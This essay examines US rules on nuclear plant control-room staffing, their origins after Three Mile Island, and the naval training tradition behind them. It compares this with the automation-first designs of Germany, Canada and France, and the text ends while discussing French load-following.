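A US plant with one running reactor must have at least two licensed operators and two licensed senior operators on site on every shift. The NRC set this minimum in 1983 as part of its response to Three Mile Island. It had already told plants to add a shift technical advisor to each crew. Existing plants must still meet the minimum, but since the mid-1980s they have been able to give the advisor's job to one of the senior operators.

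### Who has to be where

The rules before 1979 were much looser. Paragraph (k) of section 50.54 required a licensed person at the controls whenever the reactor was running, as it still does. A senior operator could be at home if "readily available on call", but had to come in for startups, refuelling and recovery from an unplanned shutdown, according to the NRC's *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses*.

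The 1983 rule added paragraph (m)(2), which requires a senior operator in the control room and another licensed person at the controls while a reactor is operating. "Operating" covers every condition except cold shutdown and refuelling, so it includes a reactor that has stopped its chain reaction but is still hot. Someone must stay at the controls even in cold shutdown if the reactor contains fuel. The senior operator who directs fuel loading must have no other duties at the time.

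The rule also sets the number of licensed people on site. The NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests from the Nuclear Power Plant Licensed Operator Staffing Requirements* (2005) reproduces the full table. In the version below, each pair gives the number of senior operators, then the number of operators.

| Site | None operating | One operating | Two operating | Three operating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
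| One reactor | 1 + 1 | 2 + 2 | – | – |
| Two reactors, one control room | 1 + 2 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 | – |
| Two reactors, two control rooms | 1 + 2 | 2 + 3 | 3 + 4 | – |
| Three reactors, two control rooms | 1 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 3 + 5 (2 + 4 if both share a room) | 3 + 5 |
| Three reactors, three control rooms | 1 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 3 + 5 | 4 + 6 |

At a one-reactor plant, two of the four licensed operators have to be in the control room and the other two are a reserve. The NRC describes the policy as having enough people to run the plant safely, plus one more in case something happens to one of them. Reactors that share a control room can share the reserve, and one senior operator licensed for both can supervise both. Two running reactors therefore need five licensed people if they share a control room, seven if they have separate ones, and eight if they are at different sites.

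### Where the numbers came from

Under the 1980 action plan, the NRC's staff had to propose rules on crew size, presence in the control room and working hours. A staff paper of July 1981, SECY-81-440, led to a policy statement on working hours in February 1982. The NRC published a proposed staffing rule that August, and the staff sent the commissioners the final version, SECY-83-52A, in March 1983. The commissioners approved it in April, and the rule took effect on 1 January 1984.

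By then the rule mostly codified existing requirements, many of them only a few years old. The NRC had already put most of the rule's substance into plants' technical specifications, the binding operating limits attached to each licence, and expected the rule to have "minimal impact".

The analysis behind the exact numbers seems fairly thin. The NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) attributes them to studies and investigations by the NRC, the industry and others after the accident. The NRC also surveyed staffing at US and foreign utilities, taking account of plant size and control-room layout, according to its *Task HF1*. Such a survey can show what utilities considered workable, but not the smallest crew that would be safe. The pattern in the table, roughly one person for each job plus a spare, looks more like a rule of thumb than a calculated result.

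TMI-2's crew in 1979 already had two operators and two supervisors with senior licences, the number the table gives for one running reactor, so the minimum would not have put more people in charge of the plant.

In the early 1990s, several events made the NRC ask whether the minimum was too low. The table includes only licensed operators, and some plants had given their operators firefighting and security duties. In an industry survey, 110 of 113 licensees replied, and all considered their staffing adequate. An NRC survey found that operators at some plants were less confident about handling complex events.

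The NRC then commissioned a study from Brookhaven National Laboratory, whose researchers visited seven plants and walked through accident scenarios with the staff. They found that utilities had no systematic method for deciding how many people they needed, and that plants with similar reactors handled the same accident very differently. All seven plants normally had more people on shift than their technical specifications required. The NRC closed the matter in 1996 without new requirements because it lacked the evidence to justify them, according to the NRC's *Issue 175*.

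The extra staff suggest that the legal minimum was not the main factor in crew size in the 1990s. Utilities evidently had work for more people than the table required, even though they were trying to cut costs. This doesn't show how many people they would have kept if the law had allowed an empty control room.

### From a shift to a payroll

Someone has to fill each post 168 hours a week. On 12-hour shifts averaging 42 hours a week, four people can cover one post if nobody is ill, on holiday or in training. If each person instead spends eight weeks a year in training and five on leave or sick, they are available for 39 weeks out of 52, or three-quarters of the year. Each post then needs 4 ÷ 0.75, or about 5.3 people.

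| Site, all reactors running | Licensed posts per shift | Senior operators needed | Operators needed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reactor | 4 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Two reactors, one control room | 5 | 11 | 16 | 27 |
| Two reactors, two control rooms | 7 | 16 | 22 | 38 |

The training and leave figures are assumptions, but the totals are close to the NRC's benchmark. NRC reviewers look for enough licensed staff to fill five rotating shifts, which comes to 20, 25 and 35 people.

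A utility can't reduce these totals much with overtime. Part 26 of the NRC's regulations limits operators to 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 hours in any 48 and 72 hours in any seven days. A utility can meet Part 26's further limits on cumulative fatigue by keeping each person's average at or below 54 hours a week over periods of up to six weeks. If everyone worked 54 hours in every week they were available, the one-reactor plant would still need about 18 licensed people, and it would have no one to cover for illness.

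Managers can waive a limit for an individual, but only under set conditions. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* gives the example of a guard who must go home once a colleague arrives, because the arrival removes the risk that justified the waiver. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements*, proposed in June 2026, would apply alternative limits during "sequestration events", in which outside conditions force staff to stay at the plant. It would also end plants' annual reports on fatigue.

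### An engineer in the control room

The task force that recommended the shift technical advisor in 1979 wanted someone on site who had the engineering knowledge to assess an accident as it happened and who would also study what had gone wrong at other plants. The second task was a response to failures such as the lost warning from Davis-Besse. After its outside safety advisers commented, the NRC reconsidered how to achieve both aims but decided that the new post was the best short-term answer.

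Advisors needed a bachelor's degree or an acceptable equivalent and special training in diagnosing accidents, but not an operator's licence. The original idea was that someone without operating duties could stand back from the controls and notice what the crew had missed. Three Mile Island gave some reason to doubt that an engineer's presence would be enough, because the head of technical support there, George Kunder, had been as puzzled as the crew. The advisors' training was meant to prepare them better for such an event.

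The main complaint was that advisors had responsibility without authority. They could tell the shift supervisor that the crew had misread the plant's condition, but they could not order anyone to act. Many were also young engineers advising people with far more experience running the plant.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the panel of experts that advises the NRC, had supported letting plants merge the advisor and senior operator jobs since 1982. ACRS (1984) endorsed the option again, but its members disagreed about whether merging the jobs was wise. David Ward thought an engineer would be a "back-seat driver" in an emergency. He preferred giving shift supervisors engineering degrees and keeping a team of engineers on call. Jesse Ebersole wanted a separate advisor. He accepted that some of the "new, green" advisors might do more harm than good, and suspected that they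 had made merging the jobs look attractive.

Ebersole cited the Air Florida airliner that hit Washington's 14th Street Bridge in 1982, arguing that a third person in the cockpit, with a different perspective, would have prevented the crash. The NRC's staff telephoned the federal investigator in charge, who said the investigation had concluded the opposite. The staff also cited a presidential task force that had found no safety reason to add a third member to airline crews.

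The staff answered Ebersole's example well but his general point less well. Flying an airliner for a few minutes after takeoff is very different from diagnosing a leak over two hours, so evidence about cockpits has little bearing on reactors either way. The staff admitted that a senior operator who was also the advisor would find it harder to take an independent view, but thought that the person's operating experience and greater acceptance by the crew would make up for this.

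In October 1985 the NRC adopted a policy that let plants either combine the jobs of senior operator and shift technical advisor or keep a separate advisor. To hold both jobs, a senior operator needed a suitable technical degree or a professional engineer's licence, among other qualifications. The NRC sent the policy to all plants in February 1986 and encouraged them to combine the jobs. This also saved plants the expense of the five or six additional people needed to cover every shift with a separate advisor.

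It is as hard to tell whether advisors made plants safer as whether licensing did, because every plant had to have them and other reforms came at the same time. The evidence on how plants used them is discouraging. In 1993 the NRC found that 79 sites had dedicated advisors, but at 20 of these the advisor was only on call. Its staff doubted that someone who had not been following the plant could quickly understand its condition. Some plants also made the advisor lead the fire brigade or handle communications during an emergency, which would take him away from diagnosing the accident.

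The NRC has since become more willing to let plants operate without an engineer on shift. In 2021 its staff explained that NuScale's small reactor design did not need a dedicated advisor, partly because the crew would have ample time to call for help. Part 53, the new licensing route, requires applicants to explain how a plant's crew will get engineering help in situations that their procedures and training do not cover. The engineer can be off site if the crew can reach him and he can see the plant's status. Ward suggested a similar arrangement in 1984, but he wanted the engineers on site.

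### Getting out of the table

An applicant that wants a smaller crew can ask for an exemption under section 50.12, but it must show that its proposal would protect the public about as well as the normal rule. The NRC's 2005 guidance divides the review into 11 steps. The applicant describes what people will do at the plant, identifies the conditions that would challenge them most, and divides the work between people and machines. It then estimates how long each task takes and whether anyone would have too much to do at once. The most important step is testing whether a crew of the proposed size can manage.

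Designers of small reactors object to the table because it requires the same crew regardless of a reactor's size. A plant with a single 50-megawatt reactor needs the same four licensed people per shift as one with a 1,000-megawatt reactor, or 20 times as many per megawatt. The table also covers no more than three reactors, with at most two in each control room. It doesn't cover a design with six small reactors run from one room, but paragraph (m) would still require six people at the controls, one for each reactor.

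The NRC partly agrees. It says in its 2026 guidance that the table reflects the way large water-cooled reactors operate, and could require "too many or too few" operators elsewhere. A crew could be too small if an earthquake or a loss of grid power upset all six reactors at once, because operators who manage them easily on a quiet day might then struggle to keep track of them. The case for a spare person also applies to small plants, where an operator is just as likely to fall ill.

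Designers also dislike asking for an exemption because they have to settle much of the design before they know whether the NRC will accept the proposed crew. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, in Power Magazine, reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh called exemptions in general "inefficient" and "not predictable". He was presenting a July 2026 proposal that would let applicants offer alternatives to some fixed criteria without an exemption. The examples are limits on things like temperature, pressure and radiation dose, so the proposal may not help with staffing.

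Part 53 removes the table for plants licensed under it. An applicant whose operators will hold individual licences proposes its own minimum crew, and the NRC reviews the plan using much the same 11 steps as for an exemption. The applicant still has to do most of the analysis, but no longer has to justify departing from a number designed for a different kind of plant. eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* requires the plant to keep to the approved crew until it has shut down permanently and removed its fuel.

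## The case for trained operators, from the nuclear navy to civilian plants

The main safety argument for keeping a licensed crew is that designers can't foresee everything that might go wrong. An automatic system responds to conditions its designers thought of. If something else happens, its response may be useless or harmful, and someone who understands the plant and has the authority to act must notice this, work out what to do, and do it. It also helps if that person is nearby, because decay heat keeps boiling water away while others look for help.

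Supporters of keeping trained operators have to show that some events fall outside what the designers analysed, that trained people handle enough of these events better than the automatic equipment would, and that the same people don't do more harm than good the rest of the time. The first claim is easy to establish, but the other two are much harder. Supporters can still accept that a computer holds the water level in a steam generator more steadily than a person does, and that operators sometimes make accidents worse.

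### Permission to depart from the licence

The NRC wrote this argument into its rules after Three Mile Island. Until then, its regulations had not allowed a plant to depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications under any circumstances. In July 1982 the commissioners voted to propose an exception for emergencies. The agency's secretary, Samuel Chilk, attached the proposal to his record of the vote, *Staff Requirements* (1982). According to the proposal, technical specifications are based on the accidents that engineers analyse during licensing, but emergencies can bring "unanticipated circumstances" in which absolute compliance could be "a barrier to effective protective action".

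The proposal's main example came from TMI-2. Accumulators are tanks that use compressed nitrogen to push water into the reactor when its pressure falls. Once the water has gone in, the nitrogen can follow and interfere with cooling the core. During the accident, the crew needed to close off the accumulators while the reactor was still at substantial pressure. Nobody had foreseen this need during licensing, and the technical specifications prohibited the action.

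The commissioners also worried about more ordinary problems, such as several failures at once bringing two procedures into conflict, or an accident taking a course that the procedure's writers hadn't imagined. Even a routine test could cause trouble if it fell due during an emergency, because it might distract the crew or take equipment they needed out of service.

The NRC issued the final rule in 1983 as paragraphs (x) and (y) of section 50.54. Paragraph (x) allows a plant to take reasonable action that departs from its licence if the action is needed immediately to protect the public and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure, according to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky had asked for this requirement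 when the NRC proposed the rule, because he understood that ordinary reactor operators did not learn the reasons behind the technical specifications.

An NRC review group had wanted the most senior NRC official available to also agree to each departure. The commissioners rejected this because they thought it would shift the burden of safety from the company to the government, and that the officials on site might not be qualified to judge. They expected plants to use the exception rarely and planned to review each case afterwards. As Chilk recorded, they also admitted that their proposal gave operators little guidance on when to depart from the licence, and asked the public for suggestions.

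The accumulator example only partly supports the argument. Once engineers know about the nitrogen problem, they can rewrite the specification or program a valve to close at the right moment. But they can do this only after someone has encountered the problem, and they can't know how many others remain. The case for a human operator is therefore strongest for a design that nobody has run before, and weakens as experience with it grows.

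The NRC has carried the exception into Part 53, its new licensing route. The test is the same, but either a senior operator or a generally licensed reactor operator can approve the departure, according to the eCFR text. The agency is thus less strict about who examines this person, but it still wants someone to have the authority to depart from the licence. In its May 2026 proposal for microreactors, the NRC stresses that they should be simple to operate and often need no pumps or people to stay safe, yet it gives operator licensing and human factors their own subpart.

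### How Rickover trained a crew

The US Navy had been trying to train such operators since the early 1950s. Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, built up its nuclear propulsion programme and ran it until January 1982. The first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*, got under way on nuclear power in January 1955, nearly three years before the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station started up.

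Rickover interviewed officer candidates himself, often harshly. Jimmy Carter, who applied as a young lieutenant, later wrote that he proudly reported his class rank at the Naval Academy and that Rickover asked whether he had done his best. Carter admitted that he hadn't always. Rickover asked why not, and turned his chair around to end the interview. (Carter got in.)

Those who passed spent about six months in a classroom studying mathematics, physics, heat transfer, materials and reactor theory. They then spent about six more months at a prototype, a working naval reactor on land, where they operated the plant under supervision and practised responding to faults. Enlisted sailors, who would do most of the panel work, went through a similar school and the same prototypes. Both groups therefore learned on a real reactor that could scram, rather than on a simulator.

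The navy relied heavily on oral examination. An examiner might ask a trainee to draw the main coolant system from memory, then explain what would happen if one pump stopped and what he would see on his instruments. The examiner could keep asking why until the trainee ran out of answers. An oral exam tests the understanding needed in an unforeseen event better than a multiple-choice exam does, although the result depends more on the examiner.

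A qualified sailor had to qualify again on his own ship. On watch, he logged readings at set intervals, repeated orders back before carrying them out, and briefed his relief before leaving. He followed written procedures exactly, step by step, a practice the navy calls verbatim compliance. If a step didn't fit the situation, he was supposed to stop and tell his supervisor instead of improvising. Inspectors came aboard regularly to question the crew and watch them deal with simulated faults.

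Rickover wanted one identifiable person to answer for each part of this work. Responsibility, he said, "can only reside and inhere in a single individual". Paragraph (y) reflects a similar idea, whether or not its drafters had Rickover in mind. It assigns the decision to a specified kind of person on shift, and a committee or distant official can't take it from that person by delaying.

### What Rickover thought of automatic control

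Naval reactors have automatic scrams, but Rickover's programme preferred simple systems that relied mainly on operators controlling the plant directly. Simple equipment has fewer parts to fail, and a crew can repair it at sea. An operator who moves the controls himself also tends to know what state the plant is in.

Some of this reasoning applies only to ships. A submarine that loses power deep under water may not be able to reach the surface, so an unnecessary scram can be more dangerous than the fault that caused it. Naval plants therefore have a "battle short" setting, which lets the captain override some automatic shutdowns. A power station can almost always tolerate an unnecessary scram, because it loses some revenue and other sources supply the grid.

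Rickover testified to Congress about his methods in May 1979, two months after Three Mile Island. He warned against expecting any one feature of his programme to work alone, because each part depended on the others. That warning applies to his admirers, who often copy the discipline but leave out the year of full-time training. It also applies to anyone who credits the navy's safety record to its operators alone, because the programme also controlled the design of the reactors, the manufacture of their parts and the inspection of the ships.

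In 1982, Senator William Proxmire asked Rickover whether people could operate civilian reactors safely, in view of Three Mile Island and other mishaps. Rickover answered "Absolutely, sir", according to Atomic Insights' *Admiral Rickover’s Final Testimony to Congress*. At the same hearing, he said he hoped the world would eventually outlaw reactors along with nuclear weapons. After he retired, Rickover examined whether GPU Nuclear was competent to run TMI-1, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, in *An Assessment of the GPU Nuclear Corporation Organization and Senior Management*.

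### From submarines to power stations

The US legal requirement that operators be licensed came out of a closed meeting in May 1954, eight months before *Nautilus* first moved under nuclear power, so naval tradition is a poor explanation for it. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, told members of Congress that his agency should not have to license operators and that plant owners could train and monitor their own. Congress sided instead with Senator John Bricker, who said that pulling the wrong lever might be "of interest to the public generally" as well as to the company.

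When the commission wrote its first licensing rule a year later, it copied the way the government licensed airline pilots. The government would test competence and health, and the employer would judge reliability. According to the NRC's history, the commission tried to keep its own role as small as possible, whereas Admiral Rickover had interviewed candidates for the nuclear navy himself.

Canada also counts against the naval explanation. It has never had a nuclear submarine, and its CANDU plants rely on computers much more than US plants do, but it still requires licensed operators in the control room.

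The navy strongly influenced how US crews worked. Admiral Hyman Rickover's organization directed the development of the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, which started up in December 1957. The utility Duquesne Light supplied the operators, but Rickover's staff oversaw their training and kept a representative at the plant who could order a shutdown. Shippingport and most later US plants used pressurized water reactors, as the navy's submarines did, so a former navy reactor operator already knew much of the equipment.

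Utilities hired many of these sailors. All four men responsible for TMI-2 on the night of the accident had served in the nuclear navy. In early 1984, 11 new plants were within a few months of applying for operating licences, and the industry didn't have enough experienced operators. That June, the NRC accepted a qualification scheme that gave credit for naval service and required a new operator to have only one year of experience, which did not have to be at a power plant. The navy had in effect paid for part of the industry's training, which made human crews cheaper.

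The navy's culture carried over to civilian plants less reliably than its people did. In 1975 Forrest Remick, who had worked as an operator, trainer and licensing examiner and later became an NRC commissioner, complained that civilian training suffered from indifferent instructors, unprofessional operators, and courses that taught people to pass examinations by rote. Navy veterans were already common in control rooms by then, four years before Three Mile Island.

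### The industry's own inspectorate

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. They chose Eugene Wilkinson as its first president. He was a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of *Nautilus*. His successor, Zack Pate, had also commanded a nuclear submarine.

Every couple of years, an INPO team that includes people on loan from other utilities visits each plant for about two weeks. The team watches shifts, questions operators, inspects equipment and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. The visits resemble the navy's inspections, but INPO can't remove a crew or shut down a reactor. It gives the company a confidential report and a grade, and has discussed the results at meetings of the industry's chief executives, where a poor performer has to face its peers. The other companies have good reason to care, because an accident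 at one plant could shut down reactors across the industry. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

INPO also collects reports of mishaps, decides which ones matter to other plants, and sends out the lessons. This work was a direct response to the failure to pass on the warning from Davis-Besse.

INPO's other main tool is accrediting training programmes. In 1985 it set up the National Academy for Nuclear Training, and within five months it had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites. Another 610 programmes had yet to qualify. Pate promised to name any utility that missed its deadline, which would suffer "considerable public embarrassment". The NRC had agreed to hold off on its own training rules for two years to see whether accreditation would work, and in 1988 it said it was satisfied.

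The campaign group Public Citizen sued the NRC, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had told the agency to set training requirements and that voluntary guidance was not enough. The NRC then wrote a rule that made systematic training compulsory but left INPO's accreditation much as it was.

Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania was the hardest test of INPO's influence. INPO had criticized the plant's managers since at least 1984, with little effect, before the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that top management was to blame, and the president and chairman both left. The NRC's history presents this as a test of whether INPO would act against a weak utility. INPO did act, but it got results only after the government had shut the plant. INPO's private criticism works better with a regulator behind it, much as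 Rickover's inspections worked because he could take a ship's crew off the reactor.

### A Soviet submarine with thirty men

The Soviet navy instead relied on extensive automation in the submarine that NATO called the Alfa. It built seven, which entered service between 1971 and 1981, had titanium hulls and could exceed 40 knots under water. Automation let the designers cut the crew to about 30, when US attack submarines carried more than 100. The crew controlled the reactor, engines and weapons from a central compartment, and the machinery spaces normally had nobody in them.

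The Alfas had a troubled record. Their reactors used a molten mixture of lead and bismuth as coolant, which gave a lot of power from a small plant but solidified below about 125°C. In port, the navy had to supply heat from the shore or keep the reactors running. The first boat's coolant froze in 1972, and the navy scrapped it after a short time in service. In 1982 a steam generator leaked on another boat, K-123, and about two tonnes of liquid metal escaped into the reactor compartment. Repairs took most of the decade. The navy had retired nearly all the others by the early 1990s.

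The known problems were mostly with the coolant, so this does not prove that automation failed. A larger crew could not have kept the lead and bismuth liquid without heat or stopped the steam generator from corroding. The boats also depended on shore crews for maintenance, so some of the work that sailors might have done on board was done ashore. There were only seven boats, their reactor was unusual, and the navy kept its accident reports secret, so we can't tell from them how often automatic control handled a fault well or badly.

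The Alfas show that a small crew could take a highly automated reactor to sea, but that crew was well trained. The Soviet navy manned them almost entirely with officers, who were better educated than the conscripts on its other submarines. Automation let it replace many ordinary sailors with a few specialists. This supports a smaller minimum crew at civilian plants, but it is very little evidence about whether a control room could run with no operators at all.

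### Where the naval model fits badly

Power reactors are far larger than submarine reactors, and habits that are sensible in one can be dangerous in the other. An hour after a scram, decay heat is roughly 1% of the reactor's previous power. TMI-2 had been producing about 2,700 megawatts of heat, so its decay heat after an hour would be about 27 megawatts, enough to boil away 12 litres of water a second at atmospheric pressure. For a submarine reactor that had been running at 80 megawatts, the figures are 0.8 megawatts and about a third of a litre a second. The submarine reactor also holds less water, so the difference in time before the core is uncovered is smaller than these figures suggest. But a small plant loses a larger share of its heat through its pipes and walls, and submarines seldom run at full power for long, which reduces decay heat further.

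Some accounts of Three Mile Island attribute the crew's fear of letting the pressurizer fill to this difference. According to these accounts, an overfilled system is an urgent danger in a submarine and decay heat is a modest one, and the operators still ranked the two that way at the civilian plant. This probably explains some of what happened, but the operators' civilian training had taught them the same fear, and a civilian instructor had ample opportunity to correct it. Experience on one reactor is only partly useful on another, which is also why the NRC ties a licence to a particular plant.

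A submarine would need a crew to navigate, fight and put out fires even if its reactor could run itself, and it can't call in an engineer from home. Its sailors have signed up for several years and can't resign because they dislike an examination, as civilian operators can. In 1987 the NRC decided to test every civilian operator itself at least once during each six-year licence. One shift supervisor called the examination week worse than his year in Vietnam, and utilities feared that good operators would leave. The agency first made the tests less stressful and then, in 1994, dropped the requirement and went back to overseeing the companies' own examinations.

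Defenders of the naval model reply that a power station has more reason than a submarine to spend money on training, because it is worth billions of dollars and may be near a city. This is a fair argument for good operators, but it applies equally to spending on better automation, and the navy's experience can't show which would improve safety more for the same money.

The most serious criticism is that naval discipline teaches obedience, whereas the case for keeping operators depends on their judgement when something unforeseen happens. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that nuclear plants make two conflicting demands on their crews, and that no organization could meet both well. Faults interact in unexpected ways, so the people nearest to them need freedom to think, but faults also spread quickly, so the crew must carry out prescribed actions at once and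 without argument.

The US submarine *Thresher* was lost in 1963 with 129 men aboard. Her reactor probably scrammed while she was deep under water. Navy procedure then required the crew to cut off steam from the reactor so that it would not cool too quickly. This protected the plant but would have taken away the boat's main source of propulsion when she needed to rise. Nobody knows exactly what happened, and investigators have disagreed about what failed first. Afterwards, the navy changed its procedures so that crews could keep using the reactor's remaining heat and restart it faster.

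The navy's defenders point out that it responded by writing better procedures, not by telling sailors to ignore them. They add that the navy required both obedience and understanding, because Rickover made operators study the theory so that they would recognize when a procedure did not fit. Paragraph (x) takes a similar approach. The crew follows the rules until an emergency makes them unsafe, and then one senior person may depart from them.

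This is a good answer in principle, but it asks a lot of that person, who has to follow instructions exactly for years and then recognize, correctly and within minutes, that they no longer apply. At TMI-2 the supervisors had the licences, the naval background and enough authority to turn the pumps back up, but they did not understand what was happening, and more authority would not have fixed that.

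## The case for automatic action first, and how countries differ

Those who favour relying first on automatic action rather than trained operators argue that people decide badly when they have to decide quickly, so machines should handle the first minutes of an upset and people should take over once they have had time to work out what has happened. West German designers built their reactors around this principle in the 1970s and 1980s. Canada, France, Japan and South Korea also automated tasks that US crews do by hand, for their own reasons. All five countries kept operators in the control room.

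### Why people need time

The IAEA's *Modern Instrumentation and Control for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), a guidebook for engineers, lists human weaknesses. People fail when they have too much or too little to do. They tend to stick to their first explanation, and in an unfamiliar situation they may follow an out-of-date procedure from habit. Much of this fits Three Mile Island, where the crew kept to a wrong first explanation for more than two hours.

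According to the guidebook, people can also recognize complicated situations, fill in missing data, and talk through an event that nobody planned for, but all of these take time. The guidebook therefore suggests automating urgent tasks, repetitive tasks, and tasks where a mistake would be dangerous and the right action is easy to specify. Nearly all common upsets need a response within seconds or minutes.

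Supporters of automatic action need to show only that a programmed response is usually better than a hurried human one, not that a machine understands the plant better than its crew. The main objection is that people also design and maintain the machine, which the IAEA calls automation's most important disadvantage. A designer can spend months on a decision that an operator would have to make in two minutes, but a designer's mistake stays in the plant until someone finds it.

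### Germany's thirty minutes

In German plants, automatic equipment had to be able to keep the reactor safe for the first 30 minutes of an accident without any action by the crew. Designers applied this requirement to about 15 kinds of initiating event, including leaks of various sizes, broken steam lines and failed pumps.

Operators could still act in that time, but only within limits and only if the action was clearly helpful. The equipment let an operator's command override the normal control system, but the limitation system overrode the operator, and the protection system overrode everything else. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, an operator could reduce the flow from pumps that the protection system had just started.

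When automatic systems can override the operators, the opposite danger is that the pumps will overfill the system. To prevent this, German designers added automatic limits on the pressure and amount of coolant.

The response to a broken steam generator tube shows how much extra automation the rule required. Radioactive coolant leaks through the break into the steam system and can escape to the air through relief valves. At a typical US plant, the operators have to work out which steam generator is leaking, close it off, and lower the reactor's pressure until the leak stops. At a German plant, radiation detectors on the steam lines send a signal straight to the protection system, and an automatic limit on coolant pressure replaces much of the operators' remaining work. According to the IAEA, this automation made complicated displays and special operator training unnecessary.

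The rule was expensive to meet. The protection system needed two different ways to detect each event, and the designers put its redundant channels in four separate rooms. A second, heavily protected building held an emergency control room, with its own diesel generators and enough water for ten hours. The main control room had about 1,500 alarms for equipment failures but only about ten that called for a specific manual action to protect the plant, and most of those gave operators more than 30 minutes to act.

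While the reactor was shut down, the automation also required someone in the control room to signal at regular intervals that he was able to work. If he didn't, the equipment stopped adding water without boron, because that water could have restarted the chain reaction.

The 30-minute rule's main limitation is that it covers only the events on the designers' list. For any other event, the half hour is reasonable to hope for but not guaranteed, and the case for having a knowledgeable person nearby is as strong as before.

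### The American counterpart

The United States has no single fixed time before a safety analysis can count on operators to act. If a plant's analysis counts on a human action, the NRC expects the owner to show that the crew can do it in the time available, often by timing crews on a simulator. Analyses have commonly assumed that operators do nothing for the first ten minutes. The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 allows more time for diagnosis after a rare accident than after a common upset, and adds time for each control the operator has to move.

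The American approach is more flexible, and it can be stricter than a flat 30 minutes if an action is difficult. But it lets an owner rely on a fast crew instead of buying equipment. The two countries seem to have differed in the same way over fires. In March 2004, NRC staff exchanged e-mails about the German fire code, and one quoted a statement that it mentioned no manual actions as an alternative means of protection. (Another pointed to a German rule on substitute measures, so the contrast may be less sharp than the quotation suggests.)

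### Losing a coolant pump, with and without a limitation system

German engineers first developed limitation systems to keep plants running. They had found that faults in the control system and most operator errors disturbed the reactor's power and sometimes scrammed it. Simulator studies showed that fairly cheap additions could prevent many of these scrams. The first such system went into the Stade plant in 1972. After several years of experience, designers rebuilt limitation systems to nearly the standard of protection equipment. Germany's nuclear standards committee, the KTA, covers them in its reactor protection rule, *Reaktorschutzsystem und Überwachungseinrichtungen des Sicherheitssystems* (1985), which replaced a 1977 version.

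Suppose one of the four main coolant pumps stops while a large German reactor is at full power. Less water then flows through the core, so the reactor has to produce less heat.

1. Sensors on the pump register its falling speed, and the limitation system lowers the maximum power it will permit.
2. The reactor is now above that maximum. The system drops a few control rods, chosen in advance, and power falls within seconds.
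3. A matching limit on the generator closes the turbine valves smoothly, so that the turbine doesn't draw more heat than the reactor is making. If this fails, a separate controller detects the falling steam pressure and reduces the generator's output later and more abruptly.
4. The permitted range of coolant pressure widens for a while, because a pump failure disturbs the pressure for harmless reasons.
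5. Once the plant is steady, the rods slowly return to their planned positions and the normal control system takes over.

The plant stays connected to the grid at reduced power. The crew can watch, find out why the pump stopped, and decide what to do next.

In a four-loop Westinghouse plant at full power, losing the same pump scrams the reactor. The online article *Reactor protection system* lists low coolant flow among the automatic scram signals for US pressurized water reactors. All the rods fall, the turbine trips, and emergency feedwater may start. The crew then opens the emergency procedures, checks that the rods are in, and adjusts feedwater so that the reactor doesn't cool too fast. Bringing the plant back to power requires much of the manual work of a normal startup.

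Both plants end up safe. The American response is simpler, and a full shutdown is the right response to almost any fault. The German response puts less stress on the equipment and gives the crew less to do in a hurry, but it requires a much more complicated system. If the limitation system fails, power stays too high and the protection system scrams the reactor anyway, so German regulators could accept somewhat less strict requirements for the limitation system.

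The complexity of limitation systems made them hard for operators to understand, so the designers had to add special screens showing what the systems were doing and why. The IAEA admits that it may seem surprising for one complicated system to make another easier to follow. It also suggests that automation may have gone far enough when most of a new function exists only to stop it interfering with neighbouring functions.

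Not all German reactors had limitation systems, and some American ones did. Damm, Krauthausen and Wolters (1999) report that the main coolant pumps of a research reactor at Jülich failed three times in 1998. Each failure tripped the reactor, which lost 35 days of operation in total. In the United States, a Westinghouse patent document by Segietes, *Method of controlling a PWR so as to prevent overpressurization*, proposed driving the rods in at full speed as soon as the main feedwater failed. The Combustion Engineering reactors at Palo Verde in Arizona can avoid a full scram by dropping selected rods when they lose a feedwater pump or the turbine's load.

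### Canada's control computers

Canada automated earlier than Germany, mainly because of the physics of its reactors. A CANDU core is large, and power can rise on one side while it falls on the other. The control system keeps power even by constantly adjusting the amount of water, which absorbs neutrons, in small compartments spread through the core. A computer can easily do this work, which would be tedious for a person.

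Douglas Point, a prototype that entered service in 1968, used a computer to regulate the reactor. At Pickering, from 1971, computers also controlled the plant's electrical output, brought the turbine up to speed, and operated the machines that refuel the reactor while it is running. At Bruce, from 1977, they controlled steam generator pressure as well. By 1983, computers were part of the safety shutdown equipment at some CANDU plants.

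Each reactor has two control computers. One controls the reactor while the other runs alongside it, ready to take over. If both fail, the reactor shuts down, so operators can't run it by hand while they wait for repairs. The emergency shutdown systems are separate from these computers.

CANDU computers also do some of what a limitation system does. A "setback" lowers power at a controlled rate, and a "stepback" lowers it suddenly. These don't always prevent a scram. In January 2001, a pump that supplies the neutron-absorbing compartments failed at the Cernavoda plant in Romania. A setback began, but one of the shutdown systems also tripped the reactor. In a later simulation, the setback alone was enough to protect the fuel.

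Canadian operators therefore move far fewer controls than American ones. They choose the target power, test equipment, watch for faults, and take over after an accident. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission still certifies each of them.

### France and the grid

France had a strong reason to automate changes of output. Nuclear plants supply about two-thirds of its electricity, so they can't all run at full power when demand falls at night or at weekends. Many French reactors can go from full power to about 20% in half an hour, and back, twice a day. They use some "grey" control rods, which absorb fewer neutrons than ordinary ones and so disturb the core less when they move.

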